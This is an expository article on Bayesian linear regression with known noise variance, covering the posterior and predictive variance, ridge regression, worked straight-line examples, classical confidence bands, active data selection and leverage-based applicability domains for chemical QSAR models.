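# Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance: the predictive distribution and its variance away from the training data

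## The model and its closed-form prediction

Bayesian linear regression predicts a number from one or more measured inputs. It returns a probability distribution over functions, rather than the single best-fitting function that ordinary linear regression returns, so each prediction comes with a variance. If the prior belief about the function is Gaussian and the analyst knows the variance of the measurement noise, the prediction and its variance have exact formulas that can be computed with matrix algebra, without simulation.

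In the familiar case of a straight-line fit, the predictive variance is small near the data and grows as the input moves away from them, so a large variance can serve as a warning that a prediction is an extrapolation. The reliability of this warning depends on the model's features, the prior, and whether the true function is close to one the model can represent.

Gauss defended least squares, which chooses the function with the smallest sum of squared errors, by arguing that it gives the "most probable values" of the unknowns when all observations are equally precise; the lecture *Bayesian Regression* reproduces the passage. With a prior belief added, this argument became standard Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian Linear Regression*, a technical note on Microsoft's research site, lists Box and Tiao's 1973 book as one of many texts that cover the model. Machine-learning researchers took up the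 model in the 1990s, partly because they wanted error bars for neural networks. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, analysed it as the case where the variance formula is exact, whereas the corresponding formula for a neural network relies on a Gaussian approximation.

### Features, weights and noise

A regression problem starts from N observations, each of them a pair: an input x, say the temperature of a chemical reaction, and a target y, say its yield. The task is to predict y at an input where nobody has measured it. A linear model turns x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x), multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An observation is this sum plus random noise:

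y = φ(x)ᵀw + ε,  with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Here w is the column of weights, φ(x)ᵀw means φ₁(x)w₁ + φ₂(x)w₂ + …, and N(0, σ²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². For a straight line the feature vector is (1, x), so the first weight is the intercept and the second the slope. With (1, x, x², x³) the same model fits a cubic. Bishop, in the textbook chapter *Linear Models for Regression* (2006), stresses that "linear" refers to the weights. The fitted function can curve in x as much as the features do, and the algebra stays simple because w enters only through a weighted sum. This requires the analyst to fix the features before seeing the data. The exact theory does not cover a network that learns its features as it trains.

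We assume that the noise is independent across observations and that its variance σ² is known and the same at every input.

Let Φ be the design matrix, whose rows are the feature vectors of the N training inputs, and let y, when written on its own, be the column of N observed targets. Then Φw is the column of function values at the training inputs, and y − Φw is the column of errors for a given w.

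### The prior is a belief about functions

The prior on the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S₀, written w ~ N(0, S₀). The diagonal entries of S₀ are the variances of the individual weights, and the off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of weights vary together. Each choice of weights defines a function, so this is also a prior over functions. The University of Edinburgh course note *Bayesian regression* illustrates this with straight lines sampled from a prior that gives slope and intercept a standard deviation of 0.4 each, and the lines bunch up around the origin. If large intercepts are plausible, the intercept needs a larger prior variance.

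The prior variance of the function value at x is φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x), and the prior covariance between the function values at x and x′ is φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x′). Williams and colleagues recommend considering this covariance when choosing S₀. Many users make S₀ a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives all the weights the same variance and makes them uncorrelated. But the same S₀ implies different beliefs about the function depending on whether the features are bell-shaped or S-shaped, and the user may not have intended either belief.

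### The posterior, by completing the square

What the data contribute is the likelihood: the probability density of the observed targets, regarded as a function of w. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, so their densities multiply and their exponents add:

p(y | w) ∝ exp( −(y − Φw)ᵀ(y − Φw) / 2σ² ).

The product (y − Φw)ᵀ(y − Φw) is just the sum of squared errors. By Bayes' rule the posterior, meaning the distribution of the weights given the data, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and the prior density is proportional to exp(−½ wᵀS₀⁻¹w). The exponent of the posterior is therefore −½ times

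wᵀS₀⁻¹w + (y − Φw)ᵀ(y − Φw)/σ².

Multiplying out and collecting the terms by their power of w gives

wᵀ(S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)w − 2wᵀΦᵀy/σ² + a term without w.

This is quadratic in w, and a density whose exponent is a quadratic of this kind is Gaussian. All that remains is to find its mean m_N and covariance S_N. A Gaussian with that mean and covariance has, in the same place,

(w − m_N)ᵀS_N⁻¹(w − m_N) = wᵀS_N⁻¹w − 2wᵀS_N⁻¹m_N + a term without w.

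The two expressions agree for every w only if their quadratic parts match and their linear parts match. The quadratic parts give the covariance at once. The linear parts require S_N⁻¹m_N = Φᵀy/σ², which gives the mean:

S_N⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

m_N = S_NΦᵀy/σ²

The Gaussian prior is conjugate to the likelihood here, meaning that the posterior is also Gaussian. For most other priors, the posterior has no closed form and has to be approximated. If the prior has a nonzero mean m₀, the posterior covariance is unchanged and the posterior mean becomes S_N(S₀⁻¹m₀ + Φᵀy/σ²).

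The formulas are easier to read with a single constant feature, φ(x) = 1, whose weight has prior variance s². The posterior precision (inverse variance) is then 1/s² + N/σ², where the prior contributes 1/s² and each of the N observations contributes 1/σ². The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean, which is zero, and the mean of the targets, weighted by 1/s² and N/σ² respectively. The matrix version does this in every direction of weight space at once. The posterior precision can differ greatly between directions, because the training inputs may carry a lot of information about one combination of weights and almost none about another.

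The matrix ΦᵀΦ is a sum of one term, φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ, per observation. So the observations can arrive in any order and in batches of any size, and the posterior after one batch serves as the prior for the next. Bishop demonstrates this with noisy points from a known line. After one observation, lines sampled from the posterior all pass close to that point. Two points define a line, so the posterior is fairly compact after the second observation, and it is much narrower by the twentieth.

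### Ridge regression is the posterior mean

Take S₀ = s²I, the same prior variance s² for every weight. Multiplying the posterior formulas through by σ² turns the mean into

m_N = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy,  with λ = σ²/s².

The posterior mean is the same as the estimate from ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Rasmussen and Williams, in the textbook chapter *Regression* (2006), credit this method to Hoerl and Kennard (1970). The two estimates agree because the log posterior density is, up to an additive constant and a positive factor, the negative of the penalised error. The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, and the penalised error is smallest there. In the Bayesian model, λ should be larger when the observations are noisier relative to the likely size of the weights.

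As s² tends to infinity, the prior becomes flat, λ tends to zero, and m_N approaches the least-squares estimate (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy, provided that ΦᵀΦ is invertible. If two features are nearly identical across the training inputs, ΦᵀΦ is close to singular, and *Linear Models for Regression* warns that the least-squares weights can then have large magnitudes. Adding λI with λ > 0 ensures that the matrix is invertible.

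The prior pulls the weights towards zero more strongly in some directions than in others. Along an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ/σ² with eigenvalue d, the posterior variance is 1/(d + 1/s²), and if d is positive, the posterior mean is d/(d + 1/s²) times the least-squares estimate. When the data determine the direction well, d is large and the prior has little effect. When d is near zero, the posterior mean goes to zero and the variance stays close to its prior value s². Rasmussen and Williams show a small example with three observations in which the slope is much better determined than the intercept. The prior pulls the intercept towards zero and leaves the slope close to its maximum-likelihood value.

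Ridge regression, in its usual form, computes only m_N. The Bayesian derivation also gives S_N, which together with σ² determines the variance of a prediction at a given input.

### From weights to predictions

A prediction at a new input x should account for every set of weights that the data leave plausible. The posterior predictive distribution does this by weighting the distribution of y for each fixed w by the posterior density of that w, then integrating over all w. One can do the integral directly, but another Edinburgh course note, *Bayesian inference and prediction*, gives a shorter derivation that needs only two facts about Gaussians.

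The first fact is that a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. The function value f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw is such a sum. Its mean is φ(x)ᵀm_N. Its variance is the expected square of its deviation from that mean, which is φ(x)ᵀ(w − m_N). Writing the square as a product of this number with its own transpose gives

E[ φ(x)ᵀ(w − m_N)(w − m_N)ᵀφ(x) ] = φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x),

because the expectation of (w − m_N)(w − m_N)ᵀ is the definition of S_N. The second fact is that the sum of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, with means and variances that add. A new observation is f(x) plus fresh noise, and the fresh noise played no part in any training observation, so it is independent of whatever the posterior learned. Hence

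y at x ~ N( φ(x)ᵀm_N , φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) + σ² ).

The predictive variance is the sum of two terms. The weight variance, φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x), comes from not knowing the weights and depends on x, while the noise variance, σ², is the same everywhere. Under a flat prior, statisticians call the weight variance divided by σ² the leverage. The weight variance alone describes uncertainty about the underlying function at x, but predicting a new measurement there requires both terms.

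More data can reduce only the weight variance, because a new observation would scatter around the function with variance σ² even if the weights were known exactly. Bishop states that the weight variance goes to zero as the number of observations goes to infinity. This requires the observations to keep adding information in every direction of feature space. If someone measures a straight line a million times at x = 0, the intercept becomes almost certain but the slope keeps its full prior variance, so the weight variance at x = 1 stays large no matter how many more measurements are taken at x = 0.

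Williams and colleagues derive a bound on the average weight variance at the training inputs. This average equals σ²γ/N, where N is the number of training inputs. With the prior S₀ = s²I, γ is the sum of the ratios d/(d + 1/s²) over the eigenvector directions. Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, so γ is at most the number of weights, and it effectively counts the weights that the data rather than the prior determine. A model with far more observations than weights therefore has, on average, a weight variance well below the noise variance at its training inputs. The bound covers only those inputs, and the weight variance can be many times larger elsewhere.

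Many authors call the weight variance epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) and the noise aleatoric (from chance). The lecture notes *Week 3* point out that this division depends on the choice of model. If the yield of a reaction also depends on pressure, and pressure is not among the features, its effect can only appear in the model as noise. Adding pressure as a feature would give that effect a weight, which more data could help estimate, so σ² is irreducible only for a given φ.

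If predictions are judged only by squared error, the best single guess is the predictive mean, regardless of the variance. With S₀ = s²I, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the same prediction. *Bayesian inference and prediction* describes two situations where the variance does matter. First, an uncertain prediction can be a signal for a person to step in or for someone to collect more data of that kind. Second, errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. For example, a baker who particularly wants to avoid waste should bake less than the expected demand, and how much less depends on how uncertain the demand is.

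### What one more observation does

Suppose a new observation comes in at an input x′, and write u for its feature vector φ(x′). By the posterior formula the inverse covariance gains one term:

S_new⁻¹ = S_N⁻¹ + uuᵀ/σ².

The matrix uuᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the single vector u. A standard identity (Sherman and Morrison's) gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind without starting afresh:

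S_new = S_N − S_N u uᵀ S_N / (σ² + uᵀS_Nu).

One can check it by multiplying the right-hand sides of the two equations. Apart from the identity matrix, every term is a multiple of uuᵀS_N, and the coefficients cancel. Now put φ(x) on both sides of S_new to get the weight variance at an arbitrary input x:

φ(x)ᵀS_newφ(x) = φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) − (φ(x)ᵀS_Nu)² / (σ² + uᵀS_Nu).

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. One more observation, wherever it lies, therefore never raises the weight variance at any input. Repeating the step extends this to any number of further observations. Bishop cites Qazaz, Williams and Bishop, *An Upper Bound on the Bayesian Error Bars for Generalized Linear Regression* (1997), for the result. Williams and colleagues prove the general version directly, showing that the weight variance from a full data set is never above the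 weight variance from any part of it.

In the expression for the drop, φ(x)ᵀS_Nu is the posterior covariance between the function values at x and x′, and the denominator is the predictive variance at x′ before the new observation. So a measurement at x′ reduces the variance at x to the extent that the two function values still vary together, and not at all if their covariance is zero. As Williams and colleagues note, an input whose function value has zero prior covariance with those at all the training inputs keeps its full prior variance.

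If the weight variance at x′ was v before the observation there, it is vσ²/(v + σ²) afterwards, which is below σ² however large v was. Equivalently, the observation adds 1/σ² to the precision 1/v, so after n observations at x′ the weight variance is below σ²/n, the variance of an average of n measurements. A single isolated observation therefore brings the predictive variance at its own location below 2σ². Williams and colleagues regard this as potentially misleading because it assumes that the noise there is no larger than where most of the data lie.

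Applying all N updates to the prior at once gives an equivalent formula, which Rasmussen and Williams derive:

φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) = φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c.

Here c = ΦS₀φ(x) contains the prior covariances between the function value at x and those at the training inputs, and K = ΦS₀Φᵀ contains the prior covariances among the training inputs' function values. The weight variance is its prior value minus the reduction due to the data. This form requires inverting a matrix with N rows instead of one with a row for each weight, which takes less computation when there are more features than observations. It also applies directly to Gaussian processes, which specify the covariance between function values without needing a list of features.

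The result that a new observation never raises the predictive variance relies on the Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, and Rasmussen and Williams note that it does not hold for models in general. Even when the variance at x falls, the error there can grow, because noise in the new target can move the predicted mean further from the true function.

### The variance does not depend on the targets

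The formula for S_N contains the prior covariance, the noise variance and the training inputs. The observed targets appear nowhere in it. They enter only the mean, as the update for one new target y′ shows:

m_new = m_N + S_Nu (y′ − uᵀm_N) / (σ² + uᵀS_Nu).

The mean moves in proportion to the difference between the new target and its predicted value. The covariance changes by the same amount whatever the size of that difference. Rasmussen and Williams describe this as a property of the Gaussian distribution. It depends on holding σ² and S₀ fixed. If an analyst estimates σ² from the data, the covariance depends on the targets through that estimate.

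The predictive variance depends on the training inputs but not on the targets. Suppose two data sets have the same inputs, but the targets lie almost exactly on a line in one and trace a clear curve in the other. A straight-line model with the same prior and the same σ² gives both the same variance at every x, even though the second data set clearly shows that a line is the wrong shape. The weight variance measures how well the inputs determine the weights, assuming that some set of weights is right.

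Because the variance depends only on the inputs, one can calculate how much a measurement would reduce it before making the measurement, and use this to choose where to measure next. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) developed three criteria for choosing data by their expected informativeness. All three depend on the assumption that the hypothesis space is correct, which MacKay thought "may prove to be their main weakness".

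## A straight line through five points

The variance formula does not use the targets, so this example omits their values. Suppose we fit a straight line to measurements of y at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with noise variance 1. In the prior, the intercept and slope are uncorrelated and each has variance 10.

For a line, ΦᵀΦ contains the number of inputs (5), their sum (0) and the sum of their squares (10). The prior adds a precision of 1/10 to each weight, so the posterior precision is 5.1 for the intercept and 10.1 for the slope. The two weights stay uncorrelated because the inputs sum to zero. The weight variance at x is therefore

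1/5.1 + x²/10.1.

| x | Variance of the function before the data | Weight variance | Predictive variance | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 260 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 4,010 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 6.39 |
| 100 | 100,010 | 990 | 991 | 31.5 |

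### Why the variance grows

An error in the intercept shifts the whole line by the same amount, so it adds 0.20 to the predictive variance at every input. An error in the slope tilts the line about x = 0, so its effect at x is the error multiplied by x. The slope has a standard deviation of √(1/10.1), or about 0.31, which makes the height of the line uncertain by about 3.1 at x = 10 and 6.3 at x = 20. The slope's contribution to the variance is the square of this, so it grows with the square of the distance from x = 0. Far from the data, the intercept and the noise hardly matter, and the predictive standard deviation is close to 0.31 times that distance.

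Within the range of the training inputs, noise accounts for most of the predictive variance. The weight variance exceeds the noise variance only from about x = 2.85, a little beyond the last measurement. Between −2 and 2, the predictive standard deviation varies only from 1.09 to 1.26, so someone who looked only at this range might conclude that the weight variance was not worth computing.

Although the variance grows away from the data, it stays well below its prior value. At x = 10, the variance of the function was 10 + 10 × 100 = 1,010 before the data and is 10.1 afterwards, so the five measurements removed about 99% of it. They also removed about 99% at x = 100, though the remaining variance of 990 is still too large for most purposes. The prior allows steep slopes, so it implies very large variance at distant inputs, and the data reduce the variance of the slope by the same factor at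 every x.

The variance grows more slowly when there are more measurements or the inputs are more spread out. Taking four measurements at each of the five inputs instead of one would reduce the weight variance at x = 10 from 10.1 to 2.5. Moving the original five inputs to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 would reduce it to 2.7 with five measurements instead of 20.

### Moving the inputs away from zero

Now move the measurements to x = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and keep the same prior. The inputs sum to 25 and their squares to 135, so the posterior precision matrix has 5.1 and 135.1 on its diagonal and 25 off it. Inverting it gives the weight variance

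(135.1 − 50x + 5.1x²)/64.01 = 1/5.1 + 0.0797(x − 4.90)².

The intercept and slope now have a correlation of −0.95. The data fix the height of the line near x = 5, so a steeper line must have a lower intercept. Ignoring the correlation and adding the two separate contributions would give a weight variance at x = 5 of 2.11 + 25 × 0.0797, or about 4.1, instead of the correct 0.20.

The predictive variance is smallest at x = 25/5.1, about 4.90, slightly below the data mean of 5. The difference comes from the prior on the intercept, which has mean 0 and variance 10. This prior carries the same information as a measurement of 0 at x = 0 with noise variance 10, which has a tenth of the weight of a real measurement. The minimum is at the weighted average of the five inputs and this extra one, (5 × 5 + 0.1 × 0)/5.1. The prior on the slope does not affect the position of the minimum.

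This tenth of a measurement sits five units from the centre of the data, so it also helps determine the slope. This reduces the coefficient of the squared distance from 0.099 in the earlier case to 0.080 here. The spacing of the inputs is the same in both cases, so under a flat prior the move would only have shifted the variance curve sideways. An analyst who does not want the choice of origin to matter can use x − 5 as the feature instead of x. The intercept is then the height of the line at x = 5, and the original formula applies with x replaced by x − 5. The weight variance at x = 10 becomes 2.67, compared with 2.27 under the uncentred prior.

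A tighter prior on the intercept moves the minimum closer to x = 0. With a variance of 0.1, the prior is equivalent to ten measurements at x = 0, and the variance of the function is smallest at x = 25/15, or about 1.67, which is well outside the data.

### Leaving out the intercept

Shrinking the prior variance of the intercept to zero amounts to removing the intercept from the model. The only feature left is x. The slope has posterior precision 135 + 0.1, and the weight variance is

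x²/135.1.

Without an intercept, the variance of the function at x = 5 is 0.19, almost the same as with one. At x = 10 it is 0.74 instead of 2.27. At x = 0 it is exactly zero instead of 2.11, although the nearest measurement is three units away. The variance there was already zero under the prior, because every line the model allows passes through the origin.

This certainty is justified when the analyst knows that the line goes through the origin. According to lecture slides on regression from Purdue University, there are many such cases. For example, a car that has driven for zero hours has covered zero distance, and it would be wasteful to use data to estimate that. But if the analyst drops the intercept for convenience, the zero variance comes from an unchecked assumption.

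Suppose the true line has an intercept of 2. The fitted slope is then too large by about 50/135.1 = 0.37 on average, because it makes up for the missing intercept. The mean prediction is 0.9 too low at x = 3 and 0.6 too high at x = 7. With five points and a noise standard deviation of 1, these errors are too small to detect reliably. At x = 0 the prediction is 2 too low, even though uncertainty in the weight contributes zero variance there. At x = 10 it is 1.7 too high, about twice the standard deviation of 0.86 that the formula gives for the function at that point.

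With the inputs centred on zero, dropping the intercept would change the weight variance at x = 10 by only 0.2. Dropping it matters most when the data lie far from the origin, which is also when they give the least information about whether the line passes through the origin.

### The classical bands

Statisticians drew bands of this shape around regression lines long before machine learning took up the Bayesian model. If the prior variances tend to infinity, the weight variance becomes

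σ²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

where n is the number of observations, x̄ is the mean input and Sxx is the sum of squared deviations from it. For inputs −2 to 2 this is 1/5 + x²/10, which differs from the earlier result by about 1% at x = 10. Classical statistics has the same expression for the variance of the fitted height of the line. Lecture slides from TU Graz use it with σ² replaced by the mean squared error, an estimate of the noise variance from the residuals.

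With known σ² and a flat prior, the Bayesian 95% interval for the line at a single input has the same endpoints as the classical 95% confidence interval. Both extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the fitted line. Adding σ² to the variance gives the interval for a new observation, which is also the same in both approaches.

In 1929, Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling sought a band that contains the entire true line with a stated probability. LibreTexts' *The Working Hotelling Bands* explains that intervals valid at single inputs do not guarantee this. When σ² is known, consider the ratio of the fitted line's squared error to the line's variance at each input. The maximum of this ratio over all inputs is (w − m_N)ᵀS_N⁻¹(w − m_N), which has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each weight. Its 95% point is 5.99, so a 95% band must extend √5.99 = 2.45 standard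 deviations on either side of the fitted line. A band of 1.96 standard deviations contains the whole line only about 85% of the time.

When the analyst has to estimate σ², the multipliers come from the t and F distributions and are larger. With five points the difference is considerable. These are the half-widths at x = 10 for the centred inputs, supposing that the mean squared error happens to equal 1:

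| 95% band for | σ² known | σ² estimated |
|---|---|---|
| the line at this input | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| the whole line | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| one new observation | 6.6 | 10.7 |

The multiplier for the whole line doesn't depend on how many heights one reads off it, because the same two weights determine them all. Each new observation also has its own noise, so the multiplier that the Purdue University slides give for simultaneous prediction intervals increases with the number of predictions.

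A 95% confidence interval and a 95% Bayesian interval can have the same endpoints but mean different things. If someone measured at the same five inputs again and again, 95% of the resulting confidence intervals would contain the true height, whatever the true line was. The Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the line's height, given these five targets and this prior.

With the informative prior of variance 10, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average over lines drawn from the prior, but the rate for one particular line can be lower. If the true slope is 20, more than six prior standard deviations from zero, the prior pulls the estimate down slightly. The effects of this bias and of the slope's uncertainty on the prediction both grow with distance from the data, and at x = 10 the interval contains the truth in about 91% of repetitions.

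The TU Graz slides give the Working–Hotelling band for the true line "within the range of the data". The algebra also works outside that range, but the band's coverage there depends on the relationship staying straight, which we cannot confirm from the five points.

### Where to measure next

Return to the inputs −2 to 2, and suppose the experimenter can afford one more measurement anywhere between −2 and 10. One of the criteria in MacKay's 1992 paper is the total information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the weights (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). A tutorial for laplax, a software library that adds approximate Bayesian uncertainty to neural networks, restates the formula. In the notation used here it is

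½ log(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the weight variance at the candidate input. The gain is 0.09 at x = 0, 0.23 at x = 2 and 1.20 at x = 10. Since v is a parabola that opens upwards, its maximum over any interval lies at one of the ends. The best choice is therefore x = 10, as far from the existing data as the experimenter can go.

This advice works well for a straight line. A measurement at x = 10 reduces the variance of the slope from 0.099 to 0.011, which improves predictions everywhere except close to x = 0. The average weight variance at the five original inputs falls from 0.39 to 0.21. A new measurement at x = 2, among the points of interest, would reduce that average only to 0.32. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, observe that linear models couple parameters and predictions tightly, so learning about the parameters typically reduces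 uncertainty about all predictions.

MacKay also considered what to do when only certain predictions matter, such as the height of the line at a single input u. For a straight line, the best place to measure is generally not u itself. The laplax tutorial treats it as obvious that one learns most about a point by sampling there, but this holds for its example network rather than for lines in general. The variance at u falls most with a measurement at 6.1u, so the best input for predicting at x = 2 is x = 12.2. Within the allowed range, a measurement at x = 10 cuts the variance at x = 2 from 0.59 to 0.17, while one at x = 2 cuts it to 0.37. If u = 0, the experimenter should measure at 0, because a measurement at 10 would barely reduce the variance there (from 0.196 to 0.193).

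All of this holds only if the noise is no greater at the far end. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, a training point far from the boundary between two classes adds little to the posterior precision. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that this is because a small shift of the boundary would not change how the model classifies the point.

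The procedure also assumes that the true function is a straight line. MacKay cautions in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that the criteria assume a correct hypothesis space. This limitation is most serious at the end of the range, where the criterion places new measurements and the assumption has not yet been tested. If the true function bends after x = 2 and the target at x = 10 is 5 units below the fitted line, that one target lowers the prediction at x = 2 by 0.98, although the standard deviation for the function there is by then only 0.41. Repeating the procedure does little to expose the problem. The first four new measurements all go to x = 10 and the fifth goes to x = −2. None ever goes to the gap between 2 and 10, because the weight variance remains a parabola, with its maximum at one end of the range, whatever the targets are.

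In more flexible models, the preference for extremes can be harmful even when the model is right, because a distant measurement may have no bearing on the predictions that matter. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian process. They place measurements ever further from the interval of interest and ever further apart, and the total information gain goes to infinity while the information about the function in that interval goes to zero. In a simulated classification task with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled inputs and a budget of 50 labels, they found that choosing by total information gain favoured the extremes of the input space and did far worse than choosing at random. Their alternative, which averages the expected gain over the inputs where someone will need predictions, avoided this failure.

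*Evaluation of uncertainty estimations for Gaussian process regression* (2024), a study of models that predict energies and forces in molecules, found a milder version of the same trade-off. Picking the most uncertain configurations for training removed the large bias in the most uncertain predictions, but made the average error significantly worse than picking at random. According to the study, this sampling produces a "maximally distant training set", which can raise the average error inside a fixed range of configurations but will probably help outside it.

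## Chemical property models with many inputs

When a model has one input, a plot of the data shows whether a prediction is an extrapolation, but with four or more inputs no single plot shows this, and checking each input separately can miss an extrapolation. This matters in chemistry, where regulators sometimes have to rely on a model's prediction for an untested substance.

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from descriptors, which are numbers that summarise the molecule's structure or physical properties. Many QSARs are ordinary linear regressions whose feature vector consists of a constant and the descriptors, so the variance formula applies to them directly.

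### The domain of applicability

In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what information should accompany a QSAR when regulators consider using it. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list a defined endpoint (the property the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible.

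The domain of applicability is the set of chemicals for which the model's predictions have a given reliability. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) illustrates it with a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If the training set consists of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol is inside the domain, because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are also alcohols, but they are outside the domain because methanol is lighter and octanol heavier than anything in the training set.

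The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) advises regulators to disregard the prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain unless there is a valid reason to keep it, such as needing a number when a test is technically impossible. If a substance is near the boundary, the reliability of its prediction needs a closer check. The framework lets the model's developers choose how to define the boundary, and some don't define one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37% of the total.

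### Extrapolation that no single input reveals

The simplest domain for a model with several descriptors is a box containing every chemical whose descriptors all fall within their ranges in the training set. The 2007 guidance notes that this ignores correlations between descriptors, which can matter a great deal.

Suppose a model with two inputs and no intercept is trained on 100 observations. The inputs are standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The noise variance and the prior variance of each weight are both 1. We want predictions at (2, 2) and (2, −2). A value of 2 or −2 is not unusual for either input in a sample of this size, so both points are inside the box formed by the inputs' training ranges.

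The matrix ΦᵀΦ has 100 on its diagonal and 95 off it. Its eigenvectors are the directions (1, 1), in which both inputs rise together, and (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls. The eigenvalues are 195 and 5. The prior adds 1 to each, so the posterior precision is 196 in the first direction and 6 in the second. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have squared length 8, but (2, 2) lies along the first eigenvector and (2, −2) along the second, so their weight variances are 8/196 = 0.041 and 8/6 = 1.33.

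| Point | Variance of the function before the data | Weight variance | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 0.041 | 1.02 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 1.33 | 1.53 |

The prediction at (2, 2) is twice the sum of the two weights, which the data determine well because the inputs usually rise and fall together. The prediction at (2, −2) is twice the difference between the weights, which the data determine poorly because the inputs vary very little in opposite directions. Statisticians call a point like (2, −2) a hidden extrapolation.

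The same calculation works for any number of features. Let e₁, e₂, … be the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ, scaled to length 1, and let dⱼ be the eigenvalue for eⱼ divided by σ². If every weight has prior variance s², the posterior variance along eⱼ is 1/(dⱼ + 1/s²), as in ridge regression, so

weight variance at x = Σⱼ (eⱼᵀφ(x))² / (dⱼ + 1/s²).

Each numerator is the squared component of the new feature vector in one direction. For the denominator, multiplying ΦᵀΦ by eⱼ on both sides gives

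σ²dⱼ = Σₙ (eⱼᵀφ(xₙ))²,

the sum of the squared components of all the training feature vectors in that direction. A direction therefore adds a lot to the variance if the new point extends far along it and the training points do not.

### Leverage as a distance

QSAR modellers usually fit by least squares, which corresponds to a flat prior, and use the leverage φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x) instead of the weight variance. The OECD guidance describes leverage as a measure of a chemical's distance from the centre of the training set. The relationship between leverage and this distance is exact when the model has an intercept.

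To see this, subtract from each descriptor its mean over the training set. The intercept absorbs the shift, so under a flat prior the leverages stay the same. Write x for the descriptors, x̄ for their training mean and z = x − x̄, so that the feature vector is (1, z). The entries of ΦᵀΦ that link the constant to the descriptors are sums of centred values, which are zero. That leaves N in the top corner and the block NC below it, where C is the covariance matrix of the training descriptors (calculated with divisor N). Inverting the two parts separately gives

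leverage = 1/N + zᵀC⁻¹z/N = (1 + D²)/N.

Here D, the square root of zᵀC⁻¹z, is the Mahalanobis distance. With one descriptor, D is the number of standard deviations between the input and the training mean, and the formula is the classical one for a straight line. With several descriptors, D measures distance relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. Points of equal leverage form an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where the data vary most. In the example with two correlated inputs, D is 2.0 at (2, 2) and 12.6 at (2, −2).

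### The cut-off of three times the average

To decide whether a leverage is large, modellers compare it with the average over the training set. The leverages of the training points are the diagonal entries of the matrix Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ, and the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace. The trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

sum of leverages = tr[Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ] = tr[(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ] = tr[I] = p,

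where p is the number of weights, including the intercept. The average leverage is p/N whatever the inputs are. The 2007 guidance gives the usual "warning leverage" as 3p/N, which is three times this average.

With a Gaussian prior, the same step shows that the sum of φ(xₙ)ᵀS_Nφ(xₙ)/σ² over the training points equals the trace of S_NΦᵀΦ/σ². This trace is γ, the effective number of weights that the data determine. For the two correlated inputs, γ = 195/196 + 5/6 ≈ 1.83, slightly less than the two weights in the model.

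The formula for D implies that the leverage exceeds the 3p/N cut-off when D² exceeds 3p − 1, regardless of N. For a model with one descriptor and an intercept, the boundary is √5 = 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. With four descriptors, it is at a Mahalanobis distance of √14 = 3.7. If the descriptors had a Gaussian distribution and the training set were large, about 2.5% of new chemicals from the same distribution would fall outside the boundary with one descriptor, 0.7% with four and 0.04% with ten. The cut-off therefore excludes a smaller share of such chemicals as a model gains descriptors.

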